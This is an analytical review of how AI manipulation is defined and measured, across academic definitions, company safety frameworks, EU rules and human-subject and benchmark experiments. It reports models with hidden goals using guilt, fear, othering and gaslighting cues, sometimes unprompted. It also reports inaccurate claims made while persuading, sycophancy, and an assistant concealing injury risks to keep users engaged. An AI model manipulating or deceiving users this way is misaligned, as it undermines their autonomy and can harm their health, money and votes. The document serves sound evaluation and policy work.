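The assistants report defines deception as a strategy for inducing a false belief, so deception requires an aim, but manipulation does not. Under these definitions, an assistant could manipulate a patient with a false statement without deceiving her, which is not how most people would use the words.

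### For and against requiring intent

The best reason to require intent is that it separates manipulation from error. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts the behavioural definition from Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed. This excludes accidental misleading. It also means that an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome it can't influence, and that any outcome it intentionally causes has its action as an actual cause. Showing intent in this sense therefore also shows causation, which is useful when deciding whom to hold responsible.

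The behavioural test can separate the fitness case from the medical case, which the mechanism-based definition can't do. Suppose a tester ensures that the fitness user will keep exercising whatever the assistant tells her. If the assistant then mentions the risks, that is evidence that it had withheld them to keep her exercising. If a tester gives the medical assistant a patient who already believes the invented fact, the assistant will probably repeat it anyway, which suggests that it was never trying to change the patient's mind. Withholding the risks would then count as intentional, though no person planned it, and the invented fact would still count as a mistake. The developers would need to fix both, but probably in different ways.

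Breadth has a cost too. Kenton and colleagues defended their wide definition of manipulation on grounds of safety. Klenk replies that if too many things count, people lose sight of what manipulation is, and designers may face more requirements than they can meet. A developer who has to treat every wrong dosage or train time as manipulation may have little time left for guilt trips. (Klenk's own remedy is the indifference criterion, not intent.)

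Intent also matters to blame. Susser and colleagues observe that people who have given in to coercion resent the constraints on them, whereas people who discover that someone manipulated them feel "played". Feeling played means resenting a person who meant to steer you, and it would make little sense to feel that way about a faulty thermostat. The assistants report agrees that intent matters to blame, and treats malign intent, or indifference to the interests of the person being influenced, as a hallmark of impermissible influence. But it does so in a separate discussion of how to judge influence, after defining manipulation without intent. Testers could likewise count manipulative messages first and then ask who is to blame for them. If so, blame is a reason to investigate intent, but a much weaker reason to include it in the definition.

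Akbulut and colleagues nevertheless included intent in their 2026 definition of manipulation through the word "deliberately", which they also use to define deception. If the word refers to a human plan, their wording excludes both the withheld risks and the invented fact, although the mechanism-based definition it builds on can include them.

The main objection to an intent requirement is that it would excuse the fitness company. Klenk argues that wherever people reward effective influence, there is a strong incentive to move from rational persuasion to manipulation, which often works better. Training an assistant for engagement creates that incentive, so the assistant could learn to manipulate without anyone planning it. A definition that requires a human plan would protect a company that deliberately avoided examining what its assistant had learned.

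Intent is also hard to prove. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), an analysis of how EU law applies to chatbots, argues that an investigator can attribute intention to an AI system based on its designer's intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the system's foreseeable effects. It discusses Replika, a companion app whose maker markets it as "My AI Friend". If the developers designed the algorithm with that phrase in mind, friendship is a directly intended outcome.

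This makes intent easier to establish, but the four sources can disagree. The fitness company intended its customers to keep using the product, the product's purpose was to make them healthier, and the user intended to get fit. None of these is an intention to conceal the risk of injury, so the case would have to rest on the fourth source, foreseeable effects. A company that rewards an assistant for engagement could probably have foreseen that it would play down reasons to stop. But developers can also foresee that language models will sometimes invent medical facts. If foreseeability is enough to establish intent, developers intended those inventions too, and the intent requirement no longer separates manipulation from error.

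*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* offers a narrower rule, under which an outcome is intentional if the developers designed the algorithm to cause it. Engagement is intentional by this rule, but the invented fact is not. The silence about injuries is less clear, because it is a means that emerged during training and no designer chose it.

Attributing the intention to the assistant itself carries another risk. Weidinger and colleagues warn that people may hold a human-like system responsible for its own behaviour, which can obscure the responsibility of the company that built it. An investigator who finds that the assistant "intended" to keep its user exercising should probably ask who set the training objective.

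### For and against defining manipulation by its effects

Influence can harm people whatever its origin, and a runner's stress fracture is just as bad if nobody planned the advice that led to it. El-Sayed and colleagues, who concentrate on process, accept that rules about outcomes work well in clear-cut cases, such as company policies against content that may encourage self-harm. A company can enforce such a rule without settling a philosophical dispute about autonomy. The diet advice does some of the worst damage of the six cases, yet a tester who looked only for manipulative techniques would pass it.

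The same case shows why harm alone can't define manipulation. Under all four definitions, the assistant didn't manipulate the user, which seems right because a doctor could have given him the same arguments in good faith. An effect-based definition therefore has to specify which effect counts. A definition based on damage to health would count honest advice that turns out badly as manipulation. One based on damage to a person's reasoning would avoid this, but reasoning is much harder to observe than an injury.

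Effects also depend on the listener. The fear appeal that one user ignores might keep a more anxious user awake all night, so an effect-based definition would classify the same words differently in the two conversations. Serious effects can also be rare. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people seldom change their core beliefs, so manipulating someone's politics may be particularly difficult but also more harmful when it succeeds. A small experiment could easily miss the few people who were seriously affected.

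The assistants report also describes small shifts in behaviour that add up over time until a user's life has changed significantly. While this is happening, it can be hard to tell whether the assistant is learning what the user wants or steering them toward whatever serves its objective. Even afterwards, it may be impossible to separate the assistant's effect on the user's life from other influences.

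Nobody reads most of these conversations. El-Sayed and colleagues give this as a reason for precaution, and it also counts against any definition that can't be applied until the outcome is known. By the time enough injured users had complained for the fitness company to notice a pattern, its assistant would have given many others the same one-sided encouragement.

The two definitions from 2024 require only a likely effect, so they can be applied without waiting for an actual one. But calling a message likely to damage people's decisions is a prediction about a group of people, and it can be wrong. One user ignoring the message doesn't settle whether the prediction is right. To test it, researchers would have to show such messages to many people and compare their decisions with those of people who hadn't seen them.

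## Manipulation in risk databases, company frameworks and the EU code of practice

The definitions compared so far come from researchers who wanted to describe manipulation or test for it. Others then adapted the idea for AI risk databases, company rules for releasing models, and laws. Few kept a researcher's definition intact, and some used the word "manipulation" without defining it.

### Intent as a separate variable

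The MIT AI Risk Repository, first released in August 2024, is a public database of risks that its compilers extract from other people's taxonomies. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe a version with 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They wanted to reduce the confusion caused by using one word for different problems, or different words for the same problem.

The compilers classify each risk in two ways. One classification sorts risks by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and starts from the taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. The other sorts them by cause, recording whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. Coders choose "other" when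 a source leaves the intention unclear.

Weidinger and colleagues had used intent to separate some types of harm from others, such as misinformation from disinformation. Recording intent separately lets a reader look up a harm before considering whether it was intentional. Of the risks they coded for intent, the compilers classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. These figures describe what taxonomies discuss and don't measure how often either kind of harm happens.

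The repository's term "expected" is a looser standard than the behavioural test for intention. Under that test, Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car when he burned down his garage. The car's destruction would be intentional under the repository's wording if he expected it.

The wording also leaves open whose goal and whose expectation count. For the fitness assistant that learned not to mention injuries, a coder who attributes the risk to the developers would probably call it unintentional, since they did not expect the silence, while one who attributes it to the assistant has to decide what a language model can expect. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks arise from human decisions and system behaviour together, and that they have not formally tested whether independent users would classify new risks consistently.

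Manipulation appears in the descriptions of five subdomains, and plays a different part in each.

| Subdomain | Part played by manipulation |
|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | The aim of campaigns directed at politics, opinion or behaviour |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | A way for someone to gain a personal advantage |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Something malicious actors can do once users trust a system |
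| AI pursuing its own goals | A means by which a misaligned system might seek power or other ends |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | An ability that could contribute to mass harm |

None of the descriptions defines "manipulation". Intent also still affects classification, because the first two subdomains belong to a domain called "Malicious actors & misuse". Anyone classifying a manipulative message therefore has to consider who was behind it. A chatbot that tells a departing user how lonely it will be has no obvious category. It could go under an AI system pursuing its own goals, since that description covers faults that designers introduce by accident, such as when a system finds an unintended way to score well in training.

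The repository does not record how likely or severe any risk is, which Slattery and colleagues list as a limitation. A company deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate of both.

### Google DeepMind's capability level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets rules for severe risks from the company's most advanced models. The rules centre on "Critical Capability Levels", abilities that could bring a heightened risk of severe harm if the company added no safeguards. Version 3.0 (September 2025) introduced a level for harmful manipulation, and version 3.1 (2026) keeps the definition word for word.

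A model reaches the level if its manipulative capabilities are enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" among people who interact with it in particular high-stakes settings, and it is reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale" as a result. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so harm that a scammer could do just as well by phone doesn't count.

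The definition combines effect with severity and does not mention intent. But Google DeepMind places the level under misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm, so the relevant intent is that of someone outside the company. A large enough operation using the scam email could fall within this domain. The fitness assistant would apparently fall outside it, even if it injured many runners, because nobody was misusing it. The company says its other safety practices deal with risks outside the framework.

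The framework refers to the mechanism only through the word "manipulative", which it doesn't explain. The glossary defines harmful manipulation circularly, as the risk that people misuse models with "high manipulative capabilities". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the level puts into practice the company's research on the mechanisms of manipulation, but the level's wording includes none of those mechanisms. If a model changed millions of votes with accurate arguments, El-Sayed and colleagues would call that rational persuasion, but someone reading only the framework could not be sure whether it counts as manipulation.

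Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. It doesn't recommend the strictest protection against theft of such a model because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. Version 3.1 nonetheless raised the recommended protection slightly to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

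### How the Gemini 3 Pro report applied the level

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies this level to a particular model. It takes the distinction between process harm and outcome harm from El-Sayed and colleagues, then sets process harm aside because of the framework's "capability-focused nature".

That reason seems incomplete. Making users feel guilty is also a capability, and a model can have it whether or not anyone gives in. A better explanation is how the company sets its levels. It traces the main paths to severe harm and identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. An impaired decision with no further consequences is not on any of those paths.

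The company tested how often the model used manipulative cues (propensity) and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed (efficacy). It relied mainly on efficacy to judge whether the model had reached the level, because the level concerns misuse. The report doesn't explain why misuse makes efficacy more relevant, but someone who wants to misuse a model can instruct it to manipulate, so how often it does so unprompted matters less than how much it can change people's beliefs and behaviour.

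This choice affected how Google DeepMind judged the model. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate, which is worse under the mechanism-based definition. But in experiments with people, the company found no statistically significant difference in efficacy between the two models, and neither came near the threshold for a closer review. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level.

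External testers used about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. This is useful evidence about whether a propagandist could get help from the model. It is weaker evidence about whether the model manipulates its own users, since a friendly reply that plays on someone's guilt may contain nothing overtly harmful.

### Persuasion and manipulation in OpenAI's documents

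OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had tracked persuasion as a possible source of catastrophic harm, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The revised version tracks only severe risks whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual influence on opinion fits those criteria poorly. OpenAI instead addresses persuasion through its usage policies, its investigations of misuse and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

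The 2025 Model Spec told the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, for example through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. The rule can apply to a single conversation and needs no evidence of harm, so it covers much of what DeepMind's level leaves out. However, it applies only when the agenda is the assistant's own. If the fitness assistant doesn't mention injuries so that people keep exercising, it is debatable whether that aim is its own or its developers'.

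### The EU code and the AI Act

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that providers of the most capable general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists risks that every signatory with such a model must always assess, though a provider can decide that many other risks don't apply to its model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the four mandatory risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

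The entry on harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so a model that helped someone mislead a single finance minister could qualify. Scale here depends on who is influenced, whereas DeepMind defines it by the amount of harm.

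"Strategic" suggests that someone is pursuing a goal, but the entry does not specify whether that must be a user, a developer or the model. It lists persuasion as a means without exempting rational persuasion. It emphasizes long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, but does not require the influence to be covert. It cites the danger to democratic processes and fundamental rights as the reason for concern.

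The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the reference to democratic processes in the European Commission's code but found the wording too vague to capture the risks to elections and civic participation. It also objected that the code specifically mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation. Signatories agree to interpret the code's list of risks in good faith, by considering how probable and severe the harm is and whether it meets the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. A provider unsure whether some form of influence counts as harmful manipulation should therefore consider mainly how much damage it could do, and only secondarily whether it bypasses people's reasoning.

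Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulative systems. Like the 2023 draft, it covers techniques that have distorted behaviour as either their "objective" or their "effect", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that a practice can fall under the ban without any intention to manipulate. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the word "purposefully", which comes before "manipulative" in the same provision. The Act also keeps the draft's condition of significant harm, so a guilt trip that wastes ten minutes of a user's time would almost certainly be exempt. *Recital 29*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, extends manipulation to techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. This is broader than the definition from Susser and colleagues that Cohen (2023) used to assess the original proposal, which treated hidden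 influence as a defining feature. The recital could cover a person who sees how a chatbot is pressuring her and still gives in.

The table compares what each text asks about.

| Text | Intent, and whose | Mechanism | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues' repository | Coded separately, for a human or an AI system | Not defined | Sorted by type of harm | Not recorded |
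| Google DeepMind's capability level | A threat actor's, because the level concerns misuse | "Manipulative", undefined | Substantial change in beliefs and behaviour | Severe scale |
| OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec | The assistant's own agenda | Examples, including concealment | Not required | No threshold |
| European Commission's code | Implied by "strategic", owner unspecified | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Distorted beliefs or behaviour | Large populations or important decision-makers |
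| Article 5 | Not required, on the Future of Privacy Forum's reading | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Distorted behaviour | Significant harm |

### Why severe-risk rules need a threshold

A harm taxonomy can include minor and serious manipulation in the same entry, because adding an entry takes little work. When a model reaches one of DeepMind's levels, however, the company has to protect it more closely and produce a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it to the public. If the level required only that a model be able to manipulate someone, both Gemini models would already have reached it, since both used manipulative cues when prompted. The level would then not help the company decide which models need further safeguards.

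Flynn and colleagues say that Google DeepMind sharpened its definitions for the sake of proportionality, to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous measures. The company also uses additional expected harm at severe scale in its levels for cyberattacks and for biological and other weapons, and this common measure makes the different dangers easier to compare.

Scale cannot be read from a transcript. As a simple illustration, let *N* be the number of people who talk to a model, *p* the additional proportion it persuades compared with older methods, and *h* the average harm to each person persuaded. Then

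additional expected harm = *N* × *p* × *h*

Suppose a swindler's usual messages deceive one person in 1,000, and a model's messages deceive three, so *p* is 0.002. If each victim loses £2,000 and the swindler reaches a million people, the additional loss is £4 million. If he reaches 1,000 people, it is £4,000. If the messages were identical in both cases, a mechanism-based definition would treat them the same way. Whether either loss is severe is a further judgement, and DeepMind's framework gives no number for it.

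The threshold also leaves less severe harm uncovered. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower levels for significant but not severe harm, but only for weapons risks and for risks from AI research and misaligned models. Manipulation has no such level, though the company may add more. The company treats the slow pace of harm as a reason for less costly security, but that pace also makes the harm easier to miss. If a companion app persuades millions of people to stay online a little longer each night, few of them will have an injury to report. Akbulut and colleagues favor measuring harms well below the AI Act's threshold, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

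## Measuring process harm and outcome harm separately, 2026

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the method behind the company's tests of Gemini 3 Pro, with much fuller results. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people. They measured how often the model used manipulative tactics, as a stand-in for process harm, and how often people changed their minds or acted on what they had heard, as a stand-in for outcome harm. In the one subject area where they took both measurements, the two did not rise and fall together, which suggests that it matters whether testers define manipulation by its mechanism or by its effect.

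### The word "deliberately"

Akbulut and colleagues added the word "deliberately" to the 2024 definition, but their experiments do not measure whether manipulation is deliberate. They counted manipulative replies with a program that detected certain tactics in the text, and it could flag an appeal to guilt without any evidence of the model's goal. They could have used a behavioural test like the one Ward and colleagues ran on GPT-4, for example by telling the model that a participant had already signed a petition and checking whether the pressure stopped.

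Only the researchers had clear intentions in the study. They gave the model a hidden goal and, in some conversations, told it to use manipulative tactics. The manipulation was deliberate when the model followed those instructions, in the sense that the researchers had planned it. But the model also used the same tactics without being told to, and "deliberately" applies to those replies only if the model itself had a purpose. The researchers counted both kinds of reply, so in practice they used the 2024 definition without the added "deliberately".

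They also say that rational persuasion relies on "transparent goals", a condition that El-Sayed and colleagues did not include. The model always hid its goal, so under this wording even an accurate argument for high-speed rail was not rational persuasion. But the program would have counted such an argument as manipulation only if it contained one of the listed tactics.

In Google DeepMind's public summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) defines harmful manipulation more narrowly, as exploiting people's vulnerabilities "to trick people into making harmful choices". According to the paper, manipulation wrongs people even when their choices turn out well. Under King's definition, the experiments could hardly have produced any harmful manipulation, because the researchers made sure no choice would really hurt anyone.

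### The experiments

Each experiment covered one subject (public policy, finance or health) in one country (the UK, the US or India). Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and gave their opinion again. In the policy experiments, they considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one stable and one risky. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictional supplements, for example a sleeping tablet that worked within 20 minutes but left some users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

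They assigned participants at random to one of three ways of learning more:

- Explicit steering: participants talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as turning them against the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- Non-explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its prompt told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
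- Control: participants turned over cards with short written arguments that favoured one side, and didn't talk to an AI system.

To measure efficacy, the researchers counted a belief as flipped if a participant who initially disagreed crossed the midpoint of the scale. If a participant was neutral or already agreed, they counted the belief as strengthened when it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. These cut-offs are fairly crude, since a participant who goes from 49 to 51 counts as flipped but one who goes from 5 to 45 does not.

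In the policy experiments, participants could then sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a bonus on the investments they had chosen. In the health experiments, they could ask to see an adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants believed these offers were real until the researchers explained otherwise.

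### Eight cues and an AI judge

Propensity is the share of the model's replies that contain at least one manipulative cue. Akbulut and colleagues took eight cues from the 2024 taxonomy, after asking outside experts which ones most threatened people's ability to deliberate:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear that exaggerate a danger or invent one
- othering and maligning, which attribute bad qualities to an out-group or unfairly blame it
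- raising doubt about the user's environment, such as the people around them or the news media
- raising doubt about the user's own perception, including gaslighting
- false promises
- social conformity pressure
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers did not count flattery, fake expertise or cherry-picking, although El-Sayed and colleagues had listed all three. Leaving out cherry-picking matters most, because the researchers gave every participant one-sided information, including those who only read cards. By the standard of the 2024 list, they may have used a manipulative technique throughout the study without counting it.

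The researchers used a language model, the "judge", to do the counting. It was right 94.8% of the time on a set of clear examples that experts had labelled. The researchers then collected harder examples, mostly replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had two ordinary raters label each one. On these, the judge's accuracy fell to 57.3%. Experts also labelled a small sample of the hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the ordinary raters.

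Those last figures weaken one of the main arguments for defining manipulation by mechanism, which is that testers can recognise it from the text. Testers apparently can recognise obvious examples, but in borderline cases, professors who study manipulation and members of the public given the same written definitions agreed no more often than they would by chance.

The researchers had checked the judge only on conversations about policy, so they counted cues only there.

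### More cues, but few more changed minds

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% without it. The most common cues were fear, othering and guilt. Errors by the judge probably don't explain a gap this wide, though the exact rates are less certain.

Nobody had asked for the cues counted in the 8.8%, so a hidden goal seems to have been enough to produce some of them. In simulated conversations, where a second language model played the participant, Akbulut and colleagues also tested the model with no side to argue and instructions to help the participant decide. In that condition, 1.9% of its replies contained a cue, compared with 22.3% when it had a goal and 64.5% when it also had instructions to manipulate. The two higher rates are more than double the corresponding rates with real people, so a test that relies on simulated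 users could overstate how often a model manipulates.

In the policy experiments, more than tripling the number of cues made little difference to participants' beliefs. The table gives the share of participants whose beliefs changed, calculated from the published counts. The last column shows whether the two AI conditions differed significantly.

| Belief change | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards | Significant difference between AI conditions |
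|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% | No |
| Policy, flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% | No |
| Finance, strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% | Yes |
| Finance, flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% | No |
| Health, strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% | Yes |
| Health, flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% | Yes |

Behaviour followed a similar pattern. Around 40% of participants signed the petition in each AI condition, compared with 34% of those who read cards. In finance, 62% staked their bonus after explicit steering, 60% after non-explicit steering and 52% after reading cards. Neither AI condition differed significantly from the cards for donations, requests for advisers or supplement trials.

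The policy result does not prove that the additional cues had no effect. A rough calculation from the counts of flipped beliefs suggests that the true difference between the AI conditions could range from about 3 percentage points in favour of non-explicit steering to about 10 in favour of explicit steering. Both groups also encountered some cues, so the comparison was between many cues and fewer. If cues fell at random across replies, a conversation with five replies would include at least one about 84% of the time under explicit steering and 37% of the time without it. Even so, using the cue counts to predict how many minds each version would change would have given badly wrong results.

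The exceptions in finance and health are harder to interpret. Explicit steering strengthened more beliefs in both subjects and flipped more in health, as expected if manipulative cues work. But nobody counted cues in those conversations, and the instructions may have changed the model in other ways. Participants in the health experiments rated the explicitly steered model as more knowledgeable than the other version (3.3 out of 5, against 2.8) and more helpful, which may explain its greater effect there.

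The health results also show how strongly measured efficacy depends on what the model is compared with. People who talked to the non-explicitly steered model were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read cards. The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards on health made it dull and repetitive, and that the cards, presented as focus-group reviews, were unusually convincing. The cards were weak in finance, which makes the model look stronger there.

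An effect-based definition also has to specify which effect counts. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were less likely than British and American ones to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. A tester would therefore conclude that the model had influenced Indian participants less if they counted changed beliefs, but more if they counted actions.

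### Cues that went with less belief change

In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less belief change, while othering and raising doubt correlated with more. A simple count of cues therefore adds together tactics that may work in opposite directions, and fear and guilt are two of the three most common. The researchers corrected these correlations after the paper first appeared, so summaries of the original version may differ.

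These are correlations, and the model chose its tactics as each conversation developed. It may have used guilt mainly when participants were already resisting, or participants may have noticed the guilt trip and resented it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to assign the cues at random. King says only that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes and that this needs further research.

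These results give at best mixed support to El-Sayed and colleagues' "double impact" argument, that reducing process harm should also reduce outcome harm. They also test it only indirectly, because the experiments measured whether people moved toward the side the researchers had given the model, not whether they made worse decisions. A nervous saver who moves her money from the risky fund to the stable one may well be better off, but her change of mind still counts toward efficacy, just as it would if the model had frightened her into a mistake.

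Efficacy also includes the effect of honest persuasion. The researchers acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy", since a person may have responded to a cue, a good argument or both. This could explain why the two AI conditions had such similar results in the policy experiments. The AI could make arguments in both conditions, and those arguments may have caused most of the persuasion.

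### Information as a means of persuasion

A larger study of political persuasion, later published in *Science*, provides stronger evidence that arguments account for much of the persuasive effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Some of the instructions they gave the models were to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values, one was only to be as persuasive as possible, and one was to concentrate on facts and evidence.

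The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions. Personalisation, which El-Sayed and colleagues had ranked lowest for process harm, added less than half a point on average.

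Most of this would be rational persuasion if the claims were all true and relevant, but many weren't true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to check 466,769 claims and rated 81% as accurate. The language model's ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when they concentrated on information. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the conditions that the researchers identified as most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims in a conversation lasting a few minutes, and nearly 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate.

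The researchers conclude that inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of filling conversations with information than the reason people were persuaded. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, they found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims.

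The false claims are hard to classify under every definition. They misrepresent information, so under the 2024 definition replies containing them are manipulative if they are likely to damage people's decisions. But most of the eight cues concern emotional or social pressure, and a made-up statistic about hospital waiting times matches none of them. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used probably wouldn't flag it. A definition that requires an aim to mislead might also exclude it. In one part of the study, the researchers generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This made open-source models more persuasive and slightly less accurate, even though the researchers hadn't selected replies for being false.

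One weakness of the 2026 experiments is that the control group had no AI system to talk to. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Some of the difference between Gemini and the cards may therefore come from having a conversation at all. A chatbot with no side to argue would have been a better control, but Akbulut and colleagues used one only in their simulations.

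They also measured beliefs only at the end of the session, although a brief change of mind does less harm than a permanent one. In the political study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. It is unknown whether opinions formed under guilt or fear last as long.

### Manipulation detectors and belief change

A second 2026 experiment reached a similar conclusion about counting tactics, using a different model and tests developed by others. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the US and UK sought everyday advice from GPT-4o, for example about loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making the user dependent on it, and in others it had a benign hidden incentive or none.

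They define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities and steers people away from rational thinking, though a case doesn't need all of these features to count. Like the 2024 report on AI assistants, they separate identifying manipulation from judging it. A model that secretly steers a lonely user toward seeing friends can therefore count as manipulating her, even if it does so for her own good.

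Shen and colleagues then ran the transcripts through four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, including the one from *MentalManip*. Eight of the nine resulting measures had no significant correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception was an overall rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of only 0.14. A conversation can contain plenty of manipulative language without changing anyone's mind, and the researchers point out that the detectors may still be good at recognising such language, which is what they were designed to do.

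Language models did better when they predicted the change in belief directly from the conversation and the person's initial opinion, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. So the text contains some information about its likely effect that lists of tactics mostly miss. The predictions were still poor. Beliefs moved by nearly 16 points on average, so always predicting no change would have been off by about 16 points. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, was off by about 14. This is a problem for definitions that depend on whether a message is "likely" to affect someone, because neither the detectors nor the forecasters could estimate that very well.

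### Benchmarks without human participants

Tests with thousands of people are expensive, so developers often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts or scenarios with a scoring method. *CogManip*, which defines manipulation as strategic, covert and aimed at predefined goals, gives a very different picture, in which process and outcome are closely linked. It tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios each, with GPT-4o playing the user. A judge scored every conversation for 15 manipulation strategies and for how well the simulated user kept its independence. The correlation between the total manipulation score and the user's resistance was about −0.89, so stronger manipulation tended to go with weaker resistance.

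Human participants showed no comparable correlation. Averaging probably explains part of the difference, since the correlation for simulated users is based on 65 averages (one for each model in each type of scenario), which hide the variation between conversations. The simulated user and the judge were also both versions of GPT-4o. A model that recognises a manipulative strategy as a judge may act manipulated more readily than a person would when it sees the same strategy as a user.

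*CogManip* comes closer than the Google DeepMind study to testing for intent. Each model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and the judge checks both the reasoning and the reply for hidden strategic aims. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects what produced the reply. Each scenario also gives the model an objective that the user can't see, so some of the aims the judge finds may come from the benchmark's instructions.

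*DarkBench* (2025) doesn't measure the user's response. It tests 14 models with 660 prompts in six categories of "dark patterns", a term from software design for features that steer people into things they didn't intend. The categories include sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking, neither of which is among the eight cues. A companion chatbot that agrees with everything and tries to prolong conversations without using guilt could therefore do badly on *DarkBench* while the judge in the Google DeepMind study found few cues.

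*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif and Rosales Laguan, 2025) instead sorts manipulative content by the harm it does. Its seven categories include economic, physical, psychological and autonomy harm, and its method includes a separate analysis of intent. The models tested scored between 65.2% and 89.7%, and were consistently weak at detecting content that undermines autonomy. Undermining autonomy is the process harm that a mechanism-based definition is meant to catch, so developers who use a language model as a judge should probably check this category with particular care.

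### What happens when people can see the tactics

None of these benchmarks tests whether hiding an influence makes it more effective, which is part of the disagreement between Klenk and Susser's side. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026) provides some evidence from an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some participants, the interface labelled the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies and explained the incentive behind them. Their beliefs moved 78% less toward the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no labels.

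This kind of influence therefore seems to depend a good deal on secrecy, though manipulation can also happen in the open. The remaining 22% could be overt manipulation of the kind Klenk describes, or a response to any sound advice the chatbot gave. The labels also disclosed the tactics and the incentive together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of disclosing each. An interface that flagged only appeals to guilt might protect users less than one that disclosed who stood to gain.
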